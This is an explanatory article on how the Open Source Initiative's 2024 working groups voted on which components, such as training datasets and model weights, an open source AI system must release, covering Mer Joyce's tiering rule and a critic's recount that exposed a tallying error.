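# Mer Joyce and the 2024 working group votes on what an open source AI system must include

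## What were the working groups asked to decide, and who was in them?

The Open Source Initiative (OSI) is a non-profit founded in 1998 that maintains the Open Source Definition, the rules most of the software world uses to judge whether a program is open source. In early 2024 OSI was writing a counterpart for artificial intelligence, the Open Source AI Definition. Mer Joyce, the consultant who ran the drafting process, convened four small groups of volunteers and asked them to vote on which parts of an AI system a developer must release for it to count as open source. Each group used one existing system as a test case: Llama 2, Pythia, BLOOM or OpenCV. OSI published version 1.0 of the definition in October 2024.

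### Why OSI wanted a definition for AI

Companies were already calling their AI models open source, as Meta did when it released its language model Llama 2 in July 2023. The Open Source Initiative objected in *Meta’s LLaMa license is not Open Source* that the licence limits commercial use for some users and forbids certain purposes, while the Open Source Definition rules out discrimination against persons, groups or fields of endeavour.

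That settled the matter of Llama 2's licence but left open what a good licence for an AI system would have to cover. In *The tech industry can’t agree on what open-source AI means* (2024), Stefano Maffulli, OSI's executive director, told MIT Technology Review that someone tinkering with software needs only the source code. Someone tinkering with an AI model might need the trained model, its training data, the code that prepared the data, the code that ran the training, or several other things, depending on the goal.

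The Open Source Initiative (OSI) began its research in 2022. In early 2023 it proposed a long consultation to its partners, modelled on the one that produced version 3 of the GNU General Public License and due to finish in 2025. According to OSI's report to its board, the partners all found this too slow because the term was losing its meaning week by week and European regulators might write their own definition. The board set a deadline of October 2024 and added two conditions. AI developers, deployers, end users and "subjects" (the people affected by AI decisions) had to support the text, and the definition had to come with examples of real systems that met it.

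The talks then stalled over training data. Zuzanna Warso, director of research at the non-profit Open Future, told MIT Technology Review that withholding a key ingredient goes against the spirit of open source, and doubted that anyone can really study a model without knowing what went into it. Others held that a description of the data is often enough, since developers routinely adapt finished models by fine-tuning them, or partly retraining them on a smaller dataset. Roman Shaposhnik of the Apache Software Foundation pointed to the many developers doing this with Llama 2. Aviya Skowron of EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, said that developers were wary of being open about their data while it was unclear whether training on scraped material infringes copyright. Stefano Zacchiroli, a computer scientist at the Polytechnic Institute of Paris, wanted at least a full description of the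 data but recognised that stricter rules might not find broad support. Shaposhnik, Skowron and Zacchiroli were all members of Joyce's working groups.

In February 2024 the Allen Institute showed that full release was at least possible by publishing a model together with all its training data, as Axios reported in *“Open” software needs an AI rethink* (2024). But the argument went on, and the Open Source Initiative's *Open Source AI Definition* update of 23 February, a digest of its public forum, still lists both a yes and a no on data access. OSI set up the working groups to get past this deadlock. People who worked with AI would go through particular systems part by part and mark what they needed, instead of debating data in general.

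### Joyce and the case for co-design

Joyce is the founder and principal of Do Big Good, a design firm in Seattle. According to her speaker biography for the 2023 All Things Open conference, *Mer Joyce*, she was new media operations manager on Barack Obama's 2008 campaign and co-wrote a 2010 book, *Digital Activism Decoded*. The technology site TFiR reports that she has also worked on health and education policy in Washington State. OSI hired the firm in autumn 2023 as an outside consultant.

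The firm's method is co-design, in which the people affected by a decision help make it. The Open Source Initiative's profile *Mer Joyce* describes this as solving communal problems "by sharing knowledge and power". In Capacity Media's *Women leading the charge in open source AI*, Joyce argues that a definition with global effects needs global input. She had little interest in talk of a weak "pipeline" of women into AI, saying, "The talent is out there. It's just being overlooked." She saw her job as finding the people who are normally excluded from technology decisions and inviting them in.

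Single authors had written the earlier free software definition and Open Source Definition. OSI told its board that the new method "was not uncontroversial", because it took some influence away from technical experts and activists in the global North.

Joyce's first task was less contentious. At workshops in Raleigh, Monterey and Addis Ababa in late 2023, participants adapted the four freedoms of free software to AI. As they stand in the definition, these are the freedoms to:

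- use the system for any purpose, without asking permission;
- study how it works and inspect its components;
- modify it for any purpose, including to change its output;
- share it with others, changed or unchanged, for any purpose.

Some stakeholders complained that in-person workshops excluded everyone who could not travel. After one more session in San Jose, Joyce moved the work online, where the four working groups met.

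### The question and the list of components

The freedoms don't specify which files a developer has to hand over. For software, the Open Source Definition settles this by requiring source code, which it describes as "the preferred form in which a programmer would modify the program". Users usually receive a program in compiled form, as machine instructions that people can hardly read, so a programmer who wants to change it works from the source code. In *Open Source AI Definition* (2024), a post for the Open Source Initiative, Maffulli identifies the question still to be answered for AI: what is the preferred form to make modifications to an AI system?

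A system like Llama 2 consists of code, training data, parameters, an architecture, and documentation. Some of the code cleans the data, some trains the model, and some runs the model after training, which is called inference. The training data is the text or other material from which the model learns. Training produces the parameters, or weights, which are the numbers, often billions of them, that determine the model's output for a given input. The architecture is the structure into which those numbers fit. The documentation can include a research paper, usage instructions, or a model card, which is a short sheet on the model's intended uses and test results.

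Which of these counts as the "source" depends on what a person wants to do with the model. Fine-tuning takes little more than the weights and some code, so the weights are the preferred form for that purpose. But someone who wants to retrain the model without some category of text, or trace a bias to its origin, needs the training data. To them, the weights look more like a compiled program.

OSI did not write its own list of parts. It borrowed one from the Model Openness Framework, a Linux Foundation project that grades models by how much their developers release. White, Osborne and colleagues (2024), in *The Model Openness Framework*, define 17 components in three classes. The lowest, Class III, takes in the architecture, the final parameters and basic documentation. Class II adds the code for training, inference and evaluation, and Class I adds the training datasets, the code that prepared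 them and a full research paper. The framework therefore asks for training data only at the top. White and colleagues even hold that Class III contains everything a person needs to study, modify, redistribute and build on a model, which comes close to taking a side in OSI's dispute. (Cailean Osborne, the second author, was a member of the Pythia group.)

The working groups had only a pre-release version of this list. In the Open Source Initiative's draft *version 0.0.5*, it is a blank table for the groups to fill in, with 22 rows under the headings code, data, model and other, and one column for each freedom. The groups used a simplified definition of an AI system as something that produces an output from an input. The Open Source Initiative's *Report from BLOOM working group* gives the four questions they had to answer. What do you need to give the system an input and get an output (use)?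 What do you need to understand how it was built, what its biases are and why it gives the output it does (study)? What do you need to get a different output from it (modify)? What do you need to let others run it (share)?

Members soon found gaps in both the questions and the list. According to the Open Source Initiative's forum report on Llama 2, the group asked whether the freedom to study extends to the standard of open science or only far enough to debug the system. It also asked how the requirements apply when people use a model through a hosted service instead of running it themselves. The BLOOM group wanted to split up a catch-all row for "other libraries or code artifacts". Two people in the Pythia group could not decide on "supporting tools" without knowing what the row contained, according to the Open Source Initiative's *Report from Pythia working group*. These gaps were a problem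 for a vote because two members could tick the same row with different things in mind.

### The four systems and their groups

In the forum thread *Report on working group recommendations*, the Open Source Initiative (OSI) said it made its selection to cover a range of approaches. The table lists those reasons alongside the membership that OSI later reported to its board.

| System | OSI's reason for including it | Members | Members with ties to the system |
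|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | Commercial project, limited published science, restrictive licence | 8 | 2, both from Meta |
| BLOOM | Open science project, many details released, restrictive licence | 8 | 1, from its model governance group |
| Pythia | Open science project, permissive licence | 6 | 3, all from EleutherAI |
| OpenCV | Open source project with machine learning parts outside generative AI | 10 | 2, from OpenCV |

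OpenCV, a software library for computer vision, was unlike the other systems and did not fit the ballot well. The Open Source Initiative later acknowledged in its notes on its checklist that a list of components taken from the Model Openness Framework is closely tied to generative AI and does not apply to all machine learning.

Some members answered public calls on OSI's forum and mailing list. Joyce and her colleague Kayla Cody-Lushuzi sought out others, particularly women, trans and nonbinary people, people of colour, and people from Asia and the global South. Rahmat Akintola, who leads programmes for Women in Machine Learning and Data Science in Accra, joined the OpenCV group after such outreach and later presented the definition at a conference in Dakar. OSI gave a role to everyone who volunteered, so the groups were not a sample of any wider population. Members took part in a personal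 capacity, not on behalf of their employers.

Each group deliberately included people from the system's own team, one or two by Joyce's count, to supply technical knowledge. In OSI's final list, three of the six members of the Pythia group are from EleutherAI. Critics later treated the presence of two Meta members in the Llama 2 group as a conflict of interest. In the BLOOM group, the member from the system's own team was Danish Contractor, who had helped create the Responsible AI Licenses, a family of licences that restrict use and that includes BLOOM's.

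OSI published demographic figures for two different populations. More than half the working group participants were people of colour, 30% were black, 75% were born outside the United States, and 25% were women, trans or nonbinary, according to OSI's profile of Joyce. Of the 50 or more volunteers in the whole process, over 40% were people of colour and over 30% were women, trans or nonbinary, according to OSI's board report. In the same report, OSI estimated that 31% of the volunteers developed open source AI, 46% deployed it and 90% used it. These figures aren't broken down by group, but a rough count from the member list puts nine people in African countries, six in the OpenCV group and three in the BLOOM group. Members of the Llama 2 and Pythia groups came mostly from Europe and the United States, so the outreach changed some groups far more than others.

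The forum reports and the board report list slightly different members. The forum report on Llama 2 lists six members, plus Maffulli as convener and Joyce as facilitator, and omits Mo Zhou and Victor Lu. The Pythia report lists five and omits Hailey Schoelkopf of EleutherAI. The BLOOM report lists nine, including Deshni Govender of the German development programme FAIR Forward, whom the board report leaves out of that group. The differences are small, but they affect any count of the people who could have voted.

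### The objection to the choice of systems

A forum member with the username Aspie96 asked why BLOOM had a group when its licence already ruled it out as open source. Joyce answered that all four systems were "self-described as open" and that the original plan had included Mistral, a French company that had released models under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. *Moving a step closer to defining Open Source AI*, a February slide deck (Maffulli, 2024), does list Mistral as a candidate, along with Microsoft's Phi-2 and the Allen Institute's OLMo.

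Richard Fontana, an open source lawyer, took up the point in the Open Source Initiative (OSI) thread on the recommendations. He was puzzled that OSI would "waste its time" on models with no chance of meeting the definition, and had wondered whether the choice signalled that it might come to accept restrictive licences. Aspie96 added that three of the four systems were large language models, and that many other kinds of model, including audio models, were missing.

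Maffulli replied that this was exploratory research. The first step was to find out which components people need to exercise the four freedoms, and "at that stage the licenses are irrelevant". OSI would look at legal terms in the second step. He said the votes were similar across all four systems, so another round would mean a lot of work for little new knowledge, and there was a release schedule to keep. He asked what was so different, technically, about the components of Llama 2, Mistral and StarCoder2. Zacchiroli, who had brought up StarCoder2, a model for writing code, agreed that they would learn nothing new from its components. He wanted it included in the second step because its training dataset was unusually open.

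On the narrow question, Maffulli seems to be right. Fine-tuning Llama 2 takes the same kinds of file as fine-tuning a Mistral model, whatever the two licences permit. But his answer is hard to reconcile with OSI's stated reasons for choosing the three language models, which were largely about licences. If licences had no bearing on the first step, choosing models with different licences added nothing to it, and Mistral would have served as well as Llama 2 without raising Fontana's suspicion. A better defence of the selection would have been that the developers differed in how much they had disclosed, since Pythia's training data was available for its working group to inspect, unlike Llama 2's.

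In the summer of 2024, volunteers checked 13 systems, including Mistral's Mixtral model, against drafts of the definition. OSI listed Mixtral and Llama 2 among the systems that failed because they lacked required components.

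## How did the vote work, and what did Joyce report?

### The ballot

The groups voted in February 2024. Each member marked the components they thought a person would need to use, study, modify or share their group's system. With four freedoms and about two dozen components, that meant nearly a hundred decisions per person. Members voted by entering their initials on a public spreadsheet, so anyone could see who had marked what. This was done for transparency, according to the Open Source Initiative's report to its board. Each set of initials counted as one vote. Members of the Llama 2 group could also enter a -1 for "not required". Joyce explains in the Open Source Initiative's *We heard you* thread that she dropped this option for the other three groups because it made the voting more complicated.

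The lists differed slightly from group to group. The Llama 2 and Pythia groups voted on training code, validation code and test code in three separate rows. The BLOOM group had one row for all three, plus an extra row for model metadata. Joyce's results have a single entry for "training, validation, and testing code", and she doesn't explain in her forum post how she turned three rows of votes into one.

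The notes under each question may also have influenced the answers. Under "modify", the Open Source Initiative's Llama 2 report mentions fine-tuning, compressing the weights so that the model runs on less powerful hardware, and retrieval, which gives the unchanged model extra documents with each query. None of these requires the original training data. The notes for BLOOM and Pythia are shorter but also mention fine-tuning and optimisation. A member who followed the notes had little reason to mark training datasets under "modify", and more reason to do so under "study", where the notes mention how the system was built and what its biases are.

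### What each group marked

In the BLOOM table, inference code got 5 votes for use, 5 for study, 4 for modify and 4 for share, for a total of 18. Training datasets got 2, 5, 3 and 1, for a total of 11. The two components tied on study, so the seven-vote gap comes from the other three freedoms.

The group had eight or nine members, but no cell in the Open Source Initiative's BLOOM table has more than five votes, so several members probably never voted. If only five voted, they all agreed that studying BLOOM requires the training data.

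The Llama 2 group cast far fewer votes. Six people marked inference code as necessary for use, but only one marked it as necessary for study, one for modify and two for share. The group gave training datasets three votes, two for study and one for modify. The Pythia group gave them four, all for study. According to a critic's tabulation in the *We heard you* thread, the OpenCV group gave them four votes for use, four for study, two for modify and none for share.

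The totals below come from adding up the rows of the BLOOM, Pythia and Llama 2 tables, leaving out any -1 votes.

| Component | BLOOM | Pythia | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other libraries or code artifacts | 20 | 8 | 21 |
| Supporting tools | 20 | 4 | 0 |
| Inference code | 18 | 5 | 10 |
| Model parameters | 12 | 15 | 9 |
| Model architecture | 12 | 12 | 6 |
| Data preprocessing code | 11 | 7 | 5 |
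| Training datasets | 11 | 4 | 3 |
| Research paper | 10 | 0 | 3 |
| Usage documentation | 10 | 0 | 3 |
| All components on the list | 200 | 95 | 84 |

Maffulli's remark that the votes were similar across the four systems is roughly right. Libraries, parameters and architecture scored well for all four, and items such as sample outputs scored badly. But the BLOOM group cast more votes than the Pythia and Llama 2 groups combined, and some items scored very differently from group to group. Supporting tools, for example, got the highest possible score from five BLOOM voters and nothing from the Llama 2 group.

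Some of this looks like disagreement about what the questions meant. Only one person marked the parameters as necessary to use BLOOM, though nobody can run the model without them. Perhaps the others assumed the weights came with the inference code. In the Pythia group, inference code got just 5 votes, and the Open Source Initiative's report on that group notes that people need it only if they run the model on their own machines. People who use Pythia as a hosted service don't need it. A commenter under the same report asked how the requirements for "use" and "share" could differ, since anyone who receives a model still needs code to run it.

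The Llama 2 group had raised a version of the same problem, asking whether sharing is just a special case of letting others use the system. Its other open question was how deep the freedom to study goes, and the answer matters a good deal for the data rows. It is very hard to leave out the training datasets if the standard is open science, and much easier if the standard is lower.

The other two reports that list open questions came from the BLOOM and Pythia groups. The BLOOM group suggested new rows for the amount of computation and for the hardware and software set-up used in training. The Pythia group noted that some users may need the training data, or thorough documentation of it, to check compliance with privacy law.

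### From votes to tiers

Joyce totaled each component's votes across the four freedoms and the four working groups. She then calculated the mean of these totals, which she called μ (mu).

Her rule for sorting the components, which she put in column M of the spreadsheet, uses multiples of μ:

- above 2μ: required
- 1.5μ to 2μ: likely required
- μ to 1.5μ: maybe required
- 0.5μ to μ: likely not required
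- below 0.5μ: not required

The Open Source Initiative's profile of Joyce gives these thresholds but omits the "maybe" band, the one that contains training datasets. The band does appear in a September 2024 post in the Open Source Initiative's *We heard you* thread. (The two sources also differ on whether a component needs more than 2μ or exactly 2μ is enough.)

The BLOOM table illustrates the rule, though Joyce applied it only to the combined totals. The group cast 200 votes on 23 components, so μ is about 8.7. A component then needs more than 17.4 votes to be required and at least 13 to be likely required. Inference code, with 18, is required. Training datasets, with 11, are maybe required, as are the model parameters, with 12, the architecture, and the training code. The parameters reached the top tier only when the other groups' votes were added.

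OSI later gave training datasets a combined total of 20, which is lower than the sum of the published rows because it subtracts the Llama 2 group's negative votes. Since 20 fell in the "maybe" band, μ was more than 13.3 and no more than 20, so a component needed at least 27 votes to be required. OSI gave totals roughly twice as high for inference code, model parameters, and the training, validation and testing code.

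Because the thresholds move with the mean, μ, the rule ranks components against each other and can't establish that any one of them is necessary. If every member had marked every component as required for every freedom, every total would equal μ and every component would be rated "maybe required". Adding a few unpopular components to the ballot would lower μ and make it easier for the rest to reach the top tier.

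Adding votes across freedoms also means that a component people need for all four freedoms can collect four times as many votes as one they need only for study. Yet an open source AI system has to grant all four freedoms, so if nobody can study a system without its training data, the data should be required even if people can run the system without it. The sum is therefore a poor test of whether a component is indispensable, though it makes sense as a measure of how widely people need one, and OSI's board report describes the vote as a signal of "component priorities".

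The results look different when each freedom is counted separately. In the Open Source Initiative thread *A new draft of the Open Source AI Definition*, a commenter compared the votes for training datasets under the freedom to study with the number of participants in each group. Majorities of the BLOOM group (five of nine) and the Pythia group (four of five) had marked the datasets as necessary. In the OpenCV group it was four of nine, and the commenter pointed out that the share would be higher if some of the nine hadn't voted. Llama 2 was the only group clearly without a majority.

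### Joyce's recommendations

Joyce emailed her results to all working group members and presented them at a public town hall on 23 February. She discussed them with members on Zoom the following Tuesday, and on 1 March she posted them on the Open Source Initiative's forum for public comment. She framed them as answers to a single question, whether a given component should be required "for an AI system to be licensed as open".

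| Tier | Components |
|---|---|
| Required | Inference code; code for training, validation and testing; supporting libraries and tools; model parameters; model architecture |
| Likely required | Data preprocessing code |
| Maybe required | Training datasets; research paper; testing datasets; usage documentation |
| Likely not required | Evaluation code; model card; all other data documentation; datasets for validation and benchmarking |
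| Not required | Technical report; data card; model metadata; sample model outputs; evaluation data and results; inference code for benchmark tests |

The top two tiers contain all the code that builds or runs the model, but no datasets. The documentation is spread across the lower three tiers. Training datasets are in the middle tier, along with usage instructions and the research paper, which are far easier to release than the datasets.

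The entry "supporting libraries and tools" is hard to interpret. The groups had voted separately on "other libraries or code artifacts" and "supporting tools". Joyce's footnote to the entry describes only the libraries row and gives tokenizers (programs that cut text into the units a model processes) as an example. The "supporting tools" row, which two Pythia members had found too vague to vote on, has no separate entry in her list.

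Aspie96, the forum member who had objected to the choice of systems, also doubted two of the components, testing code and preprocessing code. Aspie96 asked why a developer should have to publish testing code if the released program doesn't test anything, and whether someone who devises a new test for an old model would have to publish that too. It also isn't obvious where preprocessing begins, since cameras crop and compress images before anyone assembles a dataset. OSI replied that there would be time to clarify what each component meant when the next draft was discussed, but the members had already voted, each with their own idea of what the rows covered.

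A slightly different version of the list appeared three weeks later in OSI's slides from a 21 March meeting of LF AI & Data, the Linux Foundation's AI branch (*Technical Advisory Council (TAC) Biweekly call*, 2024). This version has a single entry for "datasets" under "maybe required". The research paper has moved down to "likely not required", and the technical report and evaluation data have moved up to the same tier. The top two tiers are the same in both versions, so the changes did not affect what OSI went on to require.

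### The line in draft 0.0.6

A definition needs a yes or a no for each component, but Joyce did not say in her 1 March post how five tiers would become two. Zacchiroli asked in the thread whether "likely required" and "maybe required" components would count as required. Joyce answered that for draft 0.0.6 "we drew the line after 'likely required'", so components in the "maybe required" tier or below were not required. She explained that the spreadsheet had "a pretty big drop-off" between data preprocessing code and the datasets and documentation in the "maybe" tier, so this "felt like a reasonable place to draw the line".

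The line was drawn by eye after the votes were in, and OSI later called it arbitrary and described it as a hypothesis for testing. Preprocessing code got more votes than training datasets overall, but the tables for the BLOOM, Pythia and Llama 2 groups don't show a sharp drop between the two. They got 11 votes each in BLOOM, 7 and 4 in Pythia, and 5 and 3 in Llama 2 before counting any negative votes.

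The Open Source Initiative (OSI) published *version 0.0.6* of the draft on 10 March. Its checklist has six required components, the five from Joyce's top tier plus data preprocessing code. A second list contains components that "are not required, but their inclusion in public releases is appreciated". This list includes the research paper, the usage documentation and all the datasets, even training datasets. It also includes "supporting tools", although "supporting libraries and tools" is among the required components.

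The body of the draft does require developers to describe their data. To give people the preferred form for making modifications, a developer must provide "sufficiently detailed information on how the system was trained". This covers which datasets were used, where they came from, and how they were obtained, selected, labelled and cleaned. Ben Cotton, a forum member, was confused because one part of the document treated data as a precondition and another treated it as optional. He guessed that developers had to name the training data but did not have to release it. OSI confirmed that only a good description was necessary, and agreed that the checklist needed a line about it.

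The Open Source Initiative's *Members Newsletter* (2024) for March credited the change to the working groups. It said they had analysed four systems and established a list of required components, "specifically indicating that the original training datasets are not a required component". It added that this assumption still had to be tested on real systems. But the groups had not indicated this. Their votes had put training datasets under "maybe required", and a cutoff drawn after the vote left them off the required list.

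## Was the tally correct?

The Open Source Initiative (OSI) added up the votes wrongly, as it admitted in September 2024 after a critic recounted them on its forum. The critic posts as samj and signs his posts "Sam". Slashdot's *New 'Open Source AI Definition' Criticized for Not Opening Training Data* describes him as a long-time developer of Debian, a volunteer-run version of the Linux operating system. He had a stake in the outcome. In *The Missing Third Leg*, he explains that he works on pAI-OS, a personal AI operating system from the volunteer lab Kwaai, and fears competition from products that call themselves open source AI without releasing their data.

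### Twenty votes or twenty-eight

The dispute began in the Open Source Initiative's *We heard you* thread, where OSI staff asked members to stop repeating themselves and state their concerns briefly. Sam replied that 16 working group members had voted 27 times for requiring training datasets. He urged OSI to hold back the release candidate it planned to announce that week.

OSI's staff didn't know where Sam had got his numbers. They counted 20 votes, which put the datasets in the "maybe required" tier. They also called Joyce's statistics "pretty solid" and asked him to respect her work. Sam then counted the votes in the spreadsheet by hand, checked the result against the four groups' reports, and got 28, one more than he had first claimed.

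| Training datasets needed to | Llama 2 | Pythia | OpenCV | BLOOM | Sam's count | OSI's count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use | 0 | 0 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 1 |
| Study | 2 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 15 | 13 |
| Modify | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| Share | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| All four freedoms | 3 | 4 | 10 | 11 | 28 | 20 |

Someone in the thread suggested the reason was that Sam had left out the -1 votes. Sam answered that only the Llama 2 part of the spreadsheet had any, and that neither the public posts nor the groups' final reports mentioned them.

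So the eight missing votes are negative votes from the Llama 2 group: five under "use", two under "study" and one under "share". That group cast three votes for training datasets and eight against, a net of -5, which reduced the total from the other three groups from 25 to 20. Nobody in the Llama 2 group marked the datasets as necessary for use, so its five negative votes there could only cancel votes from the OpenCV and BLOOM groups.

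### How a vote for the data could count against it

Suppose a member thinks that people need the training data to study Llama 2, but not to use, modify or share it. If the member fills in every cell, the row gets one +1 and three -1s, and the datasets' total falls by two. A member with no opinion, who leaves the row blank, doesn't change the total. The datasets therefore do worse with a member who thinks one of the four freedoms is impossible without them than with a member who has no opinion.

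Something like this seems to have happened to Stefano Zacchiroli. In the Open Source Initiative thread, Sam counted 25 positive and 49 negative votes from him across all components, against 43 negative votes from everyone else combined. Sam called him by far the strongest opponent of openness in the group. Zacchiroli was baffled, because he had consistently voted that people need training datasets both to study and to modify a system.

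Both accounts can be true. If Zacchiroli also marked the datasets as unnecessary for use and for sharing, his four votes on them added up to zero. Most components on the list are unnecessary for most freedoms, so anyone who answered every question carefully would have cast many negative votes. His score of -24 probably reflects thoroughness more than hostility to openness. Sam himself came to describe the damage to Zacchiroli's cause as inadvertent. Zacchiroli replied that he hadn't had time to check the figures, but that if his votes had hurt the outcomes he was voting for, the system was "nonsense".

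The same caution applies to what Sam found about other members. He reported that Maffulli, the group's convener, and one of the two Meta members had each cast more negative votes than positive ones. The Meta member, a lawyer, "voted against requiring data every time", he wrote. OSI's count rules out a negative vote on training datasets under "modify", so "every time" can't mean all four freedoms. When another forum member concluded that Meta had exploited the process, Sam replied that this was one conclusion people could draw. But Zacchiroli, who wanted the data released, cast more than half of all the negative votes, so casting many negative votes is weak evidence of a company's strategy. Sam himself had wondered whether the members understood what a -1 would do.

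### OSI's admission

After discussing the analysis with Maffulli and Joyce, OSI's staff told Sam in the Open Source Initiative thread that he was "in fact right" and apologised. Joyce had dropped negative votes after the Llama 2 group only to keep the voting simple. OSI agreed that it could not add up votes from groups that had used different methods, and that every -1 from the Llama 2 group should become a 0.

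Sam replied in the Open Source Initiative thread, apologising for having pushed so hard and saying he had suspected an honest mistake of this kind. Nothing in the record contradicts that. Allowing a -1 was defensible, but Joyce's mistake was to combine one group's net scores with three groups' plain counts.

In its later report to the board, the Open Source Initiative described the error as an oversight that had not affected the outcome. It had removed the negative votes, tabulated the data again and got the "same results".

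### Did the recount give the same results?

OSI gave no new totals in the board report, but Sam had posted his own for every row of the spreadsheet, enough to test the claim. Neither he nor OSI made the calculation that follows.

Sam's totals add up to 529 votes over 27 rows, so the mean is 19.6. Under Joyce's rule, a component becomes "likely required" at 1.5 times the mean, or 29.4 votes. Training datasets have 28, so they stay in the "maybe" tier, but two more votes would have made them "likely required."

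Some of the 27 rows are duplicates because the ballots differed. Two groups voted on training, validation and test code separately, while the others had a single row for all three. Evaluation results also appear under two names. Merging the duplicates leaves 23 rows, the same number as on the BLOOM ballot. That makes μ exactly 23 and starts the "likely required" tier at 34.5, so training datasets are seven votes short.

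| Component | Votes without the -1s | Joyce's tier | Tier with 27 rows | Tier with 23 rows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other libraries or code artifacts | 49 | Required | Required | Required |
| Training, validation and testing code | 25, or 46 merged | Required | Maybe | Exactly 2μ |
| Inference code | 43 | Required | Required | Likely |
| Model parameters | 42 | Required | Required | Likely |
| Model architecture | 37 | Required | Likely | Likely |
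| Data preprocessing code | 35 | Likely | Likely | Likely |
| Training datasets | 28 | Maybe | Maybe | Maybe |
| Testing datasets | 27 | Maybe | Maybe | Maybe |
| Usage documentation | 23 | Maybe | Maybe | Maybe |
| Research paper | 22 | Maybe | Maybe | Likely not |
| Benchmarking datasets | 22 | Likely not | Maybe | Likely not |

OSI is therefore right about training datasets, the component people were arguing about. But if "same results" means that every component kept its tier, OSI is wrong, because with 23 rows even inference code and the model parameters drop from "required" to "likely required".

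That slip would have made no practical difference, because Joyce drew her line below "likely required". With 23 rows, the six components above the line are the same six that draft 0.0.6 required, provided that "supporting tools" (30 votes) counts as part of the libraries entry, as it seems to in Joyce's results. The "big drop-off" she saw is there too. If supporting tools is left out, training datasets got seven fewer votes than preprocessing code, the widest gap below the top entry.

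The outcome for preprocessing code is much less secure. Joyce's published list has 22 entries, with libraries and supporting tools combined into one. If their votes are combined too, μ rises to 24 and the threshold to just over 36, which leaves preprocessing code, with 35 votes, below the threshold. Whether a developer had to publish that code could therefore depend on how the rows were merged. Training datasets stay below the threshold in all three versions.

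### Sam's case for requiring the data

Sam drew a stronger conclusion from his recount, writing in a separate post that the votes, counted properly, favoured requiring training data.

One of his arguments was that people often treat training and testing datasets as a single item. Combining them would add four votes to the 28, and he placed the total of 32 above 2μ, in the "required" tier. For that to be correct, μ would have to be 16 or less, but his own totals give 19.6.

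He didn't say which μ he had used, but it may well have been the old one. He had counted 92 negative votes. Subtracting them from 529 leaves 437, which gives a μ of 16.2 over 27 rows or 19.0 over 23. The higher figure doesn't fit the Open Source Initiative thread on the recommendations, where Joyce rated model architecture "required". Architecture had at most 37 votes, so μ can't have been above 18.5. Joyce's original mean was probably close to 16, which puts 32 votes almost exactly on the boundary of the top tier.

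But this compares corrected votes with an uncorrected average. Removing the negative votes raises the mean as well as the totals, so the threshold for "required" goes up to about 39. If only the two dataset rows are merged, their 32 votes reach "likely required", which would have put the datasets above Joyce's line. This is the best result for Sam's side under the corrected numbers, but it depends on leaving the code rows split. If those are merged too, the combined datasets drop back to "maybe".

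Sam also pointed out that training, validation and testing code had scored lower than training datasets, 25 to 28, and that OSI required the code anyway. The 25 votes come from the BLOOM and OpenCV groups alone. The Llama 2 and Pythia groups voted on the three kinds of code separately, and gave training code another 13 votes and validation and testing code 4 each. Adding all of these gives 46, though that may count one person's opinion up to three times. Adding only the votes for training code still gives 38, ten more than the datasets got, so the comparison doesn't help Sam's case. OSI's staff had put the figure for code at roughly double the datasets' 20, so Joyce must have included the separate votes in some way.

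Finally, he tried k-means clustering as an alternative to Joyce's thresholds, which he considered arbitrary. This method sorts numbers into a chosen number of groups so that each number is as close as possible to its group's average. He ran it four times on his 27 totals and labelled the groups himself.

| Number of groups | Where training datasets land | Components ranked in a higher group |
|---|---|---|
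| 2 | Yes | None |
| 3 | Maybe | Libraries, inference code, parameters, architecture, preprocessing code |
| 4 | Lean yes | Libraries, inference code, parameters |
| 5 | Lean yes | Libraries, inference code, parameters |

Sam preferred two groups because the decision was a yes or a no and because he saw a "large cliff" between them. The drop between the groups is from 22 votes to 19, smaller than the drop from 35 to 30 further up the list. Using two groups also makes the research paper and the benchmarking datasets mandatory. The duplicate rows are a problem here too, because the combined row for training, validation and testing code is a "yes" while the separate row for training code is a "no".

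Merging the duplicates improves his result. With 23 rows and two groups, the "yes" group shrinks to nine components, the research paper and benchmarking datasets drop out, and training datasets stay in. So the finding that training datasets belong in the upper half of the list is fairly robust. But k-means will divide any set of numbers into as many groups as the user asks for, and with three groups, the datasets return to the middle. The result therefore depends on the choice between two groups and three, much as Joyce's depended on where to draw a line through five tiers.

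### What a study vote was worth

Joyce's thresholds and Sam's clusters both use votes added across the four freedoms, a problem that removing the negative votes does not fix. Of the 28 votes for training datasets, 15 were for study. Those 15 alone would have put the datasets in the "likely not required" tier.

A component that people need only for study could not have reached the top tier, "required", even with a unanimous vote. OSI's final list has 32 working group members, so a component that all of them marked as essential for study and nothing else would have received 32 votes. The top tier starts at 39 votes with 27 rows and at 46 with 23.

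Counting each freedom separately would remove this handicap, but it could also make most of the components mandatory. In the Open Source Initiative's BLOOM table, training datasets got five votes for study, the highest number in any cell, but so did ten other components, including the research paper and the benchmarking datasets. If three votes out of five were enough, at least 16 of the 23 components would qualify, including training datasets, usage documentation and evaluation code, and few existing systems release that much.

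## What could the votes show, and how did OSI use them?

Correcting the tally left training datasets in the "maybe required" tier, but the people involved still disagreed about what the vote meant. Zacchiroli wrote in the Open Source Initiative thread that the votes were split 50/50 and so could not count as consensus for making the datasets optional. He had raised this in March 2024, and in September he asked OSI to stop claiming that the groups had reached a consensus, "because I don't think there ever was one".

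The numbers support him. By Sam's first count, 16 people had marked training datasets as necessary for at least one freedom, which is half of the 32 members on OSI's final list. (Some members seem never to have voted, so the share among actual voters was probably higher.)

Maffulli conceded in the Open Source Initiative thread that the results did not represent a consensus under either count. He wrote that the process was meant to include and represent a wide variety of interests and "was not supposed to be democratic", and that the split on training data "simply gave us a working hypothesis". OSI later told its board that a few people had misunderstood the vote as a tool of democratic representation.

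OSI had given them some reason to, since its March newsletter presented the result as the groups' own finding. In September, one forum member recalled being surprised by how the groups had treated datasets, but accepting it as a conclusion experts had reached. And if the aim was to hear a range of interests, adding up the votes was an odd way to do it, because the totals depend on how many people joined each group and how many cells they filled in.

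Zacchiroli thought OSI was entitled to leave the data out of its requirements despite the split. He called this a political decision, and a pragmatic one in keeping with OSI's history. He thought draft 0.0.9 could be a good definition, but he wanted to reserve the name "open source AI" for systems that release their training data, with a lower tier or a label such as "open weight" for the rest. OSI kept a single threshold. Zacchiroli endorsed version 1.0 anyway, as did seven other working group members, according to the list of individual supporters in OSI's board report.

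### Voting on a technical question

Sam thought there should have been no vote. In the Open Source Initiative thread, he argued for "rough consensus", the rule the Internet Engineering Task Force uses to agree on technical standards for the internet. Anyone can join the task force's discussions, so nobody can say who would be entitled to vote.

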